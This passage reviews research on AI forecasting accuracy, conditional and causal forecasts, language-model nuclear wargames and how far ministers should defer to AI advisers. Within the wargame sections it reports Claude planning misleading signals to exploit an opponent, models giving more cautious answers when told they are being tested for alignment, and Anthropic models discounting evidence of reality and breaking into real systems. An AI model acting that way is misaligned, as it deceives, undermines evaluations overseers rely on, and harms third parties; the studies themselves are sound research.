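The specialised systems caught up with superforecasters quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and the superforecasters.

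The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least this far behind about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The corresponding figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

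Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the margins of error overlap substantially, and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The human side of the comparison is a bigger weakness, because 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

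Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. The objection is fair, because teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's own experiments. It matters less to a minister whose alternative to an AI model is a single official than to one who can call on a team of superforecasters.

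The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In mid-October Harford wrote that it was still gathering human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December. Until results appear, "likely parity" reasonably describes where the best systems stand on this test.

### Copying the market

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the price on the platform ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36p on a contract that pays £1 amounts to a forecast of 36%. A system could score well by repeating that number, which would show the traders' judgment rather than its own. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

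*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed more than 400,000 market forecasts to find out how much forecasters add beyond the market price. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market by more than chance would explain. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests, which is necessary because 527 tests will produce a few impressive results by luck.

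The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest, and both beat the market without the correction (p = 0.017 and p = 0.004, respectively). Dominus considers it fair to report these uncorrected figures because others had singled out both entries before the analysis began. That defence is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions. The weakness of the superforecasters' result is that it depends on only 57 market questions.

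The comparison put everyone at a slight disadvantage because ForecastBench measures forecasts against the price on the day they are due, which is ten days newer than the price it shows forecasters and somewhat more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). By Dominus's estimate, copying the older price would have scored about 70.9 on the index for market questions in August. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

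These index figures also shift over time without anyone forecasting better or worse, because the institute rescales the index as harder questions enter the pool. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen by almost five points, although it was based on the same two-year-old forecasts.

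The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Starting from a good public estimate is sensible, but relying on one is a problem when no price exists. ForecastBench runs its own simple models, which lack search tools, on the same questions with and without the price. With the price, they scored 68.1, less than they would have scored by copying it. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely above the score for always answering 50%.

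A novel crisis may have no market, or only one with a few badly informed traders. The simple models' results suggest that a chatbot without search tools would then be nearly useless on questions of this kind. They do not show how a system like Cassi's would do, because nobody outside the companies has run such systems both ways.

*Not So Fast* also cites a Financial Times test that compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and wrote in its reasons that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the rate cut of September 2025, for example, they kept their forecast at 100% while the market's probability was in the low nineties. One such case is weak evidence, though, because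 a market at 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, almost as good as the superforecasters' perfect 0.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters compete with bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions. It reduces the copying problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Typical questions in the spring of 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecasts.

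The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points a question, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, for example 61% where the bots gave 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, which is like giving 50.1% where the bots gave 50%. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935).

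| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress for four seasons, then closed most of the gap at once. The spring result was compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so the professionals may still have a small advantage, but almost certainly not one of 20 points.

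In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

An official who buys a single system will not get the accuracy of a small team of good bots. In the spring, the best bot scored 4.51 points below par by itself, while such teams scored about 2 below. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, much worse than averaging a few good ones.

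Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, and in the summer he thought they were close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still holds that models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks this kind of judgment matters less to forecasting than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when they have no time for analysis. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another.

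De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built that system, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But his explanation fits the Metaculus results well and weakens the first premise of the sceptical argument. If experienced people rely on a feel for events partly because they cannot read everything, an adviser that can read far more may not need that feel as much. The explanation is less reassuring in a crisis where the documents are secret and there are few past cases to analyse.

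### Separating research from judgment

Tournament results don't explain why some forecasters do better than others. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried to find out in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, April 2026). The study used 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of December. For each question, the researchers had saved about 10,000 web pages when the question was written. AI agents could search those pages as if they were the live internet, but could not find anything published later. The researchers used only models whose training data ended before October 2025. They excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because its training data ran into January 2026 and there were signs that this data included the answers.

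Each agent first did its own research. The researchers then gave the same four models ready-made summaries and did not let them search, so that any remaining difference in accuracy would come from how they weighed the same evidence.

| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
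| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast better when both had the same evidence. Claude's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better information. A ministry that cuts its AI adviser off from outside sources, perhaps for security, could lose more accuracy than it would by choosing a slightly weaker model.

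Grok had the worst Brier score even though its probabilities were the best calibrated, meaning that they most closely matched how often events happened. The researchers compare this to a weather forecaster who never looks at the radar and always gives London's average chance of rain. Her probabilities are right on average but of little use for deciding which days to carry an umbrella.

FutureSearch also built a stronger system, which scored 0.119 on the 1,367 questions that all the agents completed, compared with 0.130 for Claude. Simply averaging four agents' forecasts gave 0.125, which is about half of the same improvement. The stronger system's written reasoning differed most from the other agents' in how often it considered why its forecast might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent features in 38% of its explanations, compared with less than 10% of the other agents'. Liptay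 and colleagues used a language model to rank these features. They do not show that adding such a step would by itself make an agent more accurate.

### When threats are bargaining

Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of Claude's poor forecasts. About half were its worst by score, and the rest were those where it trailed the stronger system by the most. In the second group, a better forecast had been possible with the same evidence, which helped to separate bad reasoning from bad luck. The experts looked for errors that a skilled person would be unlikely to make, and the researchers kept only those that Claude repeated when rerun.

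The experts thought that even among these 130 forecasts, most were of high quality, but they found significant strategic errors in 24. Some were errors of method, such as relying on past frequencies after the process behind them had changed. In the most serious cases, Claude misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had said, or misread their incentives.

One case was a dispute between the Nigerian government and the country's university lecturers' union. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October 2025, after the government let a two-week ultimatum expire. The question was whether, between 15 October and the end of the year, the union would declare another nationwide strike lasting at least seven days.

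Claude put the chance at 72%, and at 75% on a second run. It relied heavily on the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back." But at the same press conference, he said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. Claude noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning.

The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month. The two sides signed an agreement on 23 December that included a 40% pay rise, and no second strike took place. FutureSearch's stronger system had put the chance of one at 30%. Its forecast took into account that the sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, that the union usually gave the government several weeks after suspending a strike, and that universities would soon close for Christmas. A separate ultimatum from Nigeria's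 main labour federation also gave the lecturers a way to wait without losing face.

The event did not happen, but that alone does not make Claude's 72% forecast absurd. According to Claude's research, most of the union's recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones, and the indefinite strike in 2022 had lasted about eight months. Claude's mistake was to treat a threat as a commitment, when a union leader has good reason to sound more determined than he is during a negotiation.

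The other published case was a recycling bill in Brazil's lower house, which had scheduled votes on it all year without holding one. Claude gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. Claude ran 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure but did not look into why the government might want the bill now. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Claude came across the summit but still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

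As with the forecasts of Brazilian inflation, Claude's weakness in these cases was in applying knowledge that text had supplied. The evidence it needed was in the pages it could search, and in the Nigerian case it had already read the most important piece. Sceptics say people learn to tell a threat from a bargaining position by negotiating, and they could reasonably see these cases as support for that argument. But the stronger system was also built on language models, and it used that kind of evidence well.

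The study cannot show that people would have done better, because no human panel answered the same questions. Experts who read a failed forecast afterwards may also overestimate how easily they would have avoided the mistake. But the count of 24 is biased downward, because the experts did not look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons. Liptay and colleagues also note that errors about leaders may dominate partly because many of the questions were about politics and policy.

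The four models are also out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 in the study, an improvement on the 0.138 the previous version scored with the same summaries and detailed instructions. Testing whether newer models still take leaders at their word would require a new set of events, because these questions cannot fairly test a model whose training data covers late 2025.

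### What happens if we do this?

Even with a perfect forecast of the Nigerian strike, the education minister would still have wanted to know how much a 40% pay rise would lower the chance of a strike, and whether 20% would do nearly as well. De Neufville thinks the lack of such information is now a bigger problem than inaccuracy. A single probability is useful to researchers who study forecasting, but people who have to act also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so.

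Comparing forecasts made for each of a government's choices can mislead about the effect of choosing one over the other. These are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome if some condition turns out to be true, whereas a causal forecast gives the chance if somebody brings the condition about. The two can differ greatly because governments do not choose their actions at random.

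Suppose that 100 of 1,000 international crises are severe and 900 are mild, and that governments send a fleet much more often in the severe ones.

| Crises | Fleet sent | Wars that followed | Fleet kept at home | Wars that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | 100 | 1 | 800 | 16 |
| All | 180 | 25 | 820 | 24 |

War followed in 14% of the crises where a government sent a fleet and in 3% of the others. A forecaster who knows only whether the fleet will sail should therefore use those figures as the probabilities of war. But a president who used them to decide whether to send the fleet would wrongly keep it at home, because sending it lowered the risk of war from 40% to 30% in severe crises and from 2% to 1% in mild ones. War followed more often when a fleet was sent only because governments send fleets when war is already likely.

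The conditional forecast is written P(war | fleet) and the causal one P(war | do(fleet)), where "do" means somebody sets the condition from outside. If the severity of the crisis is the only thing that affects both the decision and the risk, the causal forecast is the average risk across both kinds of crisis, weighted by how common each kind is. Sending the fleet every time would give a risk of 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 3.9%, and never sending it would give 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%.

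Capable models produce misleading pairs of this kind when users ask for them. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI accident causing more than a billion dollars in damage if the United States did or did not pass a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced models. The answers were 62% with the law and 8% without it. Claude gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that only a severe shock could get it through Congress so quickly, and that such a shock would probably come with heavy damage. It did not think the law would cause accidents. This was a sensible answer to the question, but a legislator who saw only the two numbers might conclude that pausing was reckless.

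### How well AI answers such questions

There is much less evidence on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Alexander reported in November 2026 that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but would not guess how it compared with a person of average intelligence. The institute was working on a new test and expected results in a few months.

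Causal forecasts are harder to check because only one of the choices is made. A set of conditional forecasts can approximate a causal forecast if it accounts for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar and that no studies show how well it works. The method would fail if the most important factor was missing from the list.

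Unlike real events, the Freeciv games that Lee and colleagues used can be replayed with a single change to see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can then score a causal forecast against the difference in outcomes. This could show whether a model confuses causes with correlations, but not whether it understands how a real rival government would react.

FutureSearch sells a more practical remedy. It instructs its forecasting system to imagine being in the room with the person deciding and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, allowing for other people's reactions. According to FutureSearch, this gives causal answers when four conditions hold:

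- a specific person is making the decision
- that person supplies the relevant background
- the decision will come soon
- it will be hard to reverse

An application for a research grant usually meets all four conditions. An ultimatum meets the last two, but a cabinet may have to agree to it, and its members may withhold secret information from an outside system. The company says its method appears to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice. This may be right, but so far the claim rests on the company's own reading of the system's reasoning, and the track record it offers is for ordinary forecasts.

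Models may also be less careful about causal claims when a decision depends on them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that language models asked for practical advice were substantially less cautious about claiming that one thing causes another when the evidence did not establish it. A minister who asks for a plan to prevent a strike may therefore get a more confident claim about the effect of a pay rise than an economist who asks the same model whether pay rises prevent strikes.

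## Simulated crises

A leader facing a novel crisis has no record of similar cases to consult, unlike an education minister facing a strike, who can look at how earlier strikes ended. Researchers have therefore put language models into invented crises to see what the models choose. How useful the results are to a leader depends partly on what is new about the crisis she faces.

### Three kinds of novelty

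Some crises combine familiar parts in a new way. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail traffic to the western sectors of Berlin. Nobody had kept a city of two million people alive by air before, but officers knew about sieges and airlifts. William Tunner, who took over the Berlin airlift that summer, had run wartime supply flights over the Himalayas to China, and much of what he had learned there applied to Berlin.

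Other crises are of a familiar type but on a new scale. In 1914 Europe's general staffs knew a great deal about war between great powers and had planned for one in detail. They knew from experience that they would need shells, but they had estimated how many from rates of fire in smaller wars, so within months their armies were running short.

The hardest cases don't fit existing categories. Before 11 September 2001, American airlines expected hijackers to demand something, such as money or a flight to another country, so they trained crews to cooperate. That was the wrong response to hijackers who meant to crash the plane. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by phone what had happened to the other planes, and attacked the hijackers within half an hour. They had no experience of such an attack, but a few sentences from people on the ground were enough to change their minds.

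The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921 between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people can calculate the odds or estimate them from similar cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unusual to group with others. Kennedy faced uncertainty in October 1962 when, as Sorensen recalled, he put the chance of war between one in three and even. A leader can act on such an estimate but has no record of similar crises to check it against. In a crisis like Berlin, an adviser could still estimate parts of the problem, such as how many flights a runway can handle. When her categories no longer fit the situation, she may not even be able to list the possible outcomes.

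### The experiments of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. The simulations began in peace, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated at first from every starting point, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons. It also reports that nobody could find a pattern that would have predicted when the models would escalate.

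No people played that game. To compare models with people, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. The participants worked in 48 teams to advise an American president on a confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

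Not all the differences pointed towards aggression. The simulated teams more often ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon help with targeting. A clearer fault was that the simulated advisers hardly argued with one another. Lamparth and colleagues describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony", and telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A president could not have used these models, all now long out of date, to rehearse a meeting of a divided cabinet.

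### Payne's nuclear tournament

A longer experiment pitted newer models against opponents that could remember earlier moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

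Every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then sent a signal declaring what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see, such as 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

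Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. The win–loss records exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Actions that roughly matched its signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
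| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Without one, it usually promised restraint, showed restraint and lost. The median score of its most extreme move per game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, for example, it was behind and won with a limited nuclear strike, having reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Two of its games ended in strategic nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme move that an accident then escalated.

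Claude behaved much the same with or without a deadline. It often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to do so. Gemini was erratic throughout and was the only model to deliberately choose strategic nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike. The deadline scenarios often had higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the government, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

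### Deception and reading the opponent

Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but often went further than it had signalled as the stakes rose. At low levels of escalation, 84% of its actions matched its signals. Between 200 and 500 on the escalation scale, 70% of its actions exceeded what it had announced. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) quotes Claude's explanation for one sudden escalation, which was that the other side expected restraint and the move "exploits that miscalculation".

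This is good evidence that a model can plan to mislead, though the game's format encouraged this by requiring separate signals and actions. However, according to an appendix, neither side saw the other's signal until both had moved, so a false signal could create a misleading reputation but could not deceive the opponent about the move it came with.

The models also reasoned about what their opponents believed, as the game asked them to. Claude's forecasts of the next move were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale vary in size. Near the bottom, 77 points separate a formal protest from a full-scale assault, while near the top 85 points is less than one step.

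Forecasts based on an opponent's past behaviour failed when the deadline changed how it behaved. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Another Claude model made the opposite error in the Nigerian strike forecast, where it took a threat too literally.

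Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Kennedy, by contrast, wrote to Khrushchev to express regret after an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban missile crisis.

### What the 95% figure means

The study's best-known figure, 95%, has been applied to both nuclear threats and nuclear use. The title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, but the article quotes Payne applying it to nuclear use. His paper reports that in 95% of games both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and that 95% of games also included "tactical use", which he defines as a move at 450 or above. Each figure must mean 20 of the 21 games. His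 definition of tactical use is a little loose, because two of the options above 450 are threats against cities, not strikes.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more common than counting by decision. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 1 − 0.98³² = 48% of games would include at least one. One of Payne's tables counts 28 moves at 450 or above, excluding final turns, out of a total of about 650. So at least 4% of decisions were at that level, and at most 11% if every final move was too.

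*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates when it asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a real country should do in 76 invented crises. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models answered single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent to respond and no winner.

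### What the rules rewarded

Payne's game had a winner, and its rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that made the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession could therefore gain territory only if its rival conceded more. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. The victory conditions did not include civilian deaths, and the models read in one briefing that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

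None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions available. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it may have been sensible play under these rules. His results are better evidence of how models pursue a goal than of whether they would advise a government to adopt it.

An experiment in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) supports this reading. The models led two nuclear powers in a border dispute and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. The models could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the researchers do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

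Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text instead. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions. Both explanations could be true, since models may learn threatening moves from the text, and the goal may give them a reason to make those moves. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and how it chooses moves, to find out how much each matters.

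### Fluent reasoning and good choices

The models wrote well about strategy. They discussed credibility, reputation and the danger of misreading defensive preparations as an attack, and Payne compares Claude's reasoning to graduate-level analysis. But models can learn these ideas from a large literature, and using them fluently does not guarantee a good decision. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, threatened to destroy cities. GPT-5.2 repeatedly recognised that its opponents were exploiting its restraint but did not change its behaviour.

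Winning a simulated crisis does not prove good judgment. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and one side ended slightly behind in territory. Payne calls its play in games without a deadline "pathologically passive", but most governments would be relieved if a real nuclear crisis ended that way. Whether GPT-5.2 chose well depends on how much worse a nuclear war is than losing some territory, and the rules of the game cannot settle that.

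### Tests that change the answer

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that nothing real is at stake. Chupilkin (2026) measured a related effect in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. He asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, in scenarios where the chance of success, public support, costs and casualties were either high or low. When he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's own average fell.

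The sentence also changed which factors most affected the answers. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths mattered most for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; they did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. A ministry that tests an AI adviser before buying it may therefore see more cautious advice than it will get in actual use.

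Chupilkin varied whether the model knew about a test, but not whether it believed the war was fictional, so the effect of that belief remains unmeasured. Other details that should be irrelevant also affect models' answers. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

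### Comparisons with people

Payne contrasts his models' play in a game with the real decisions of leaders who have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945. League and Dawson point out that games, unlike real crises, give human players a strong bias towards action. The fair comparison would be with people playing by Payne's rules, but he did not test any.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people would act similarly. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes using a model to simulate wars between the United States and its rivals. A side usually used nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was in doubt, and their use usually stayed limited. His exercises with human players suggested the same threshold. However, he had given the model lessons from earlier wargames, which may explain some of the agreement.

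*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which the rate fell to between 16% and 33%. That is about what chance would predict, since each decision had three to six options and picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. These rates do not show who chose better. The students were not experts, and another group of students might have disagreed with them just as often.

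According to the European Leadership Network, wargames suit poorly defined problems with no obvious right answer. The lack of an obvious right answer also makes wargames hard to score. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best action. Jensen and colleagues don't supply correct answers either, partly because experts can disagree sharply.

Researchers can still test whether a model gives the same advice on the same facts. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Nothing suggests that the models varied their answers to make themselves harder to exploit, as a player might. A minister who asked a model once would not know that it might recommend something very different if asked again. Human advisers are inconsistent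 too, but nobody has yet asked people the same questions repeatedly to compare them with the models.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

The reverse mistake, treating a real situation as a simulation, has already happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes security tests in which its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems.

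The models found plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real. One spent a long time checking but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Another kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of that model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the surroundings were real. The model could apparently interpret the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. A third model recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

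Klein values experts' ability to notice that a case is not what it seems, and that ability failed here. On the morning of 11 September, American air defence staff were preparing for an exercise when a controller called to report a hijacking. They asked whether it was real or part of the exercise, and he said it was real. Anthropic's models worked for ten hours or more with nobody to ask, but a model advising a minister could ask her the same question.

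## How far to defer to an AI adviser

A minister who assures a model that a crisis is real must still decide how much to rely on its answer. Suppose she puts the chance that a rival will fire on a convoy at 10%, and the model puts it at 30%. If she only consults the model, she reads its reasons and then makes up her own mind. If she gives its view weight, she might raise her estimate to 20%. If she defers, she adopts 30% because that is the model's figure. If she delegates the decision, software turns the convoy back without asking her whenever the model's estimate passes a set limit.

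She can defer to the AI on the forecast and still make the decision herself. For example, she can accept its 30% estimate and send the convoy anyway because a city will starve without it.

### Whether an expert's view replaces one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks people should defer completely to anyone they have good reason to regard as an authority. As Baril explains in her review of Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. The person need not forget those reasons, but she stops weighing them. She is justified in this if she conscientiously judges that a belief taken from the authority will survive her own later reflection better than one she works out herself. Zagzebski counts thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, so on her account an authority doesn't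 need a mind.

The main argument for replacing one's own judgment with an adviser's comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and rests on track records. Suppose an adviser answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a minister 65%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 41% of questions, with the adviser right on 28% and the minister on 13%. The minister will be right 80% of the time if she always follows the adviser, but only 72.5% of the time if she sticks to her own view in half of these disagreements, chosen at random.

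Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this argument. She thinks of an expert as an adviser whose view is one piece of evidence among others, like expert testimony that a jury weighs. Even if we should always follow the expert, she replies, we need not discard our other reasons, because the expert's view could outweigh them every time. She adds that we would do better still to follow the expert except when we know the expert is wrong.

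Zagzebski allows some exceptions. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by weighing it against what she already knows.

Deferring to the adviser, as Raz proposes, works better when the minister's reasons are always about equally good, while weighing its answer against her own, as Lackey proposes, works better when they vary. Suppose that on one question the minister has a source in the rival's cabinet, and that she is right nine times in ten when she has evidence like this. The odds in favour of her answer are 9 to 1, and the odds in favour of the adviser's are 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent and both answers were equally likely at the start, the combined odds are 9 to 4, so she has a 69% chance of being right and should overrule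 the adviser. On a question where she has only her usual 65% accuracy, the adviser has a 68% chance of being right by the same calculation. Weighing therefore beats deferring only if she can tell her good reasons from her ordinary ones. She cannot rely on feeling certain to do this, because Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Lackey also warns that a person who relies entirely on an authority may stop gathering evidence and have little to fall back on if the authority fails. A ministry that relied entirely on an AI adviser could end up in this position if the company withdrew the model during a crisis or a rival tampered with it.

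Other philosophers have defended positions between these two. Hexsel partly defends Zagzebski's view, holding that people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Lackey herself argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should neither always replace their reasons with an authority's nor always add to them. In practice, a minister has to decide which exceptions to allow.

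### Applying this to AI

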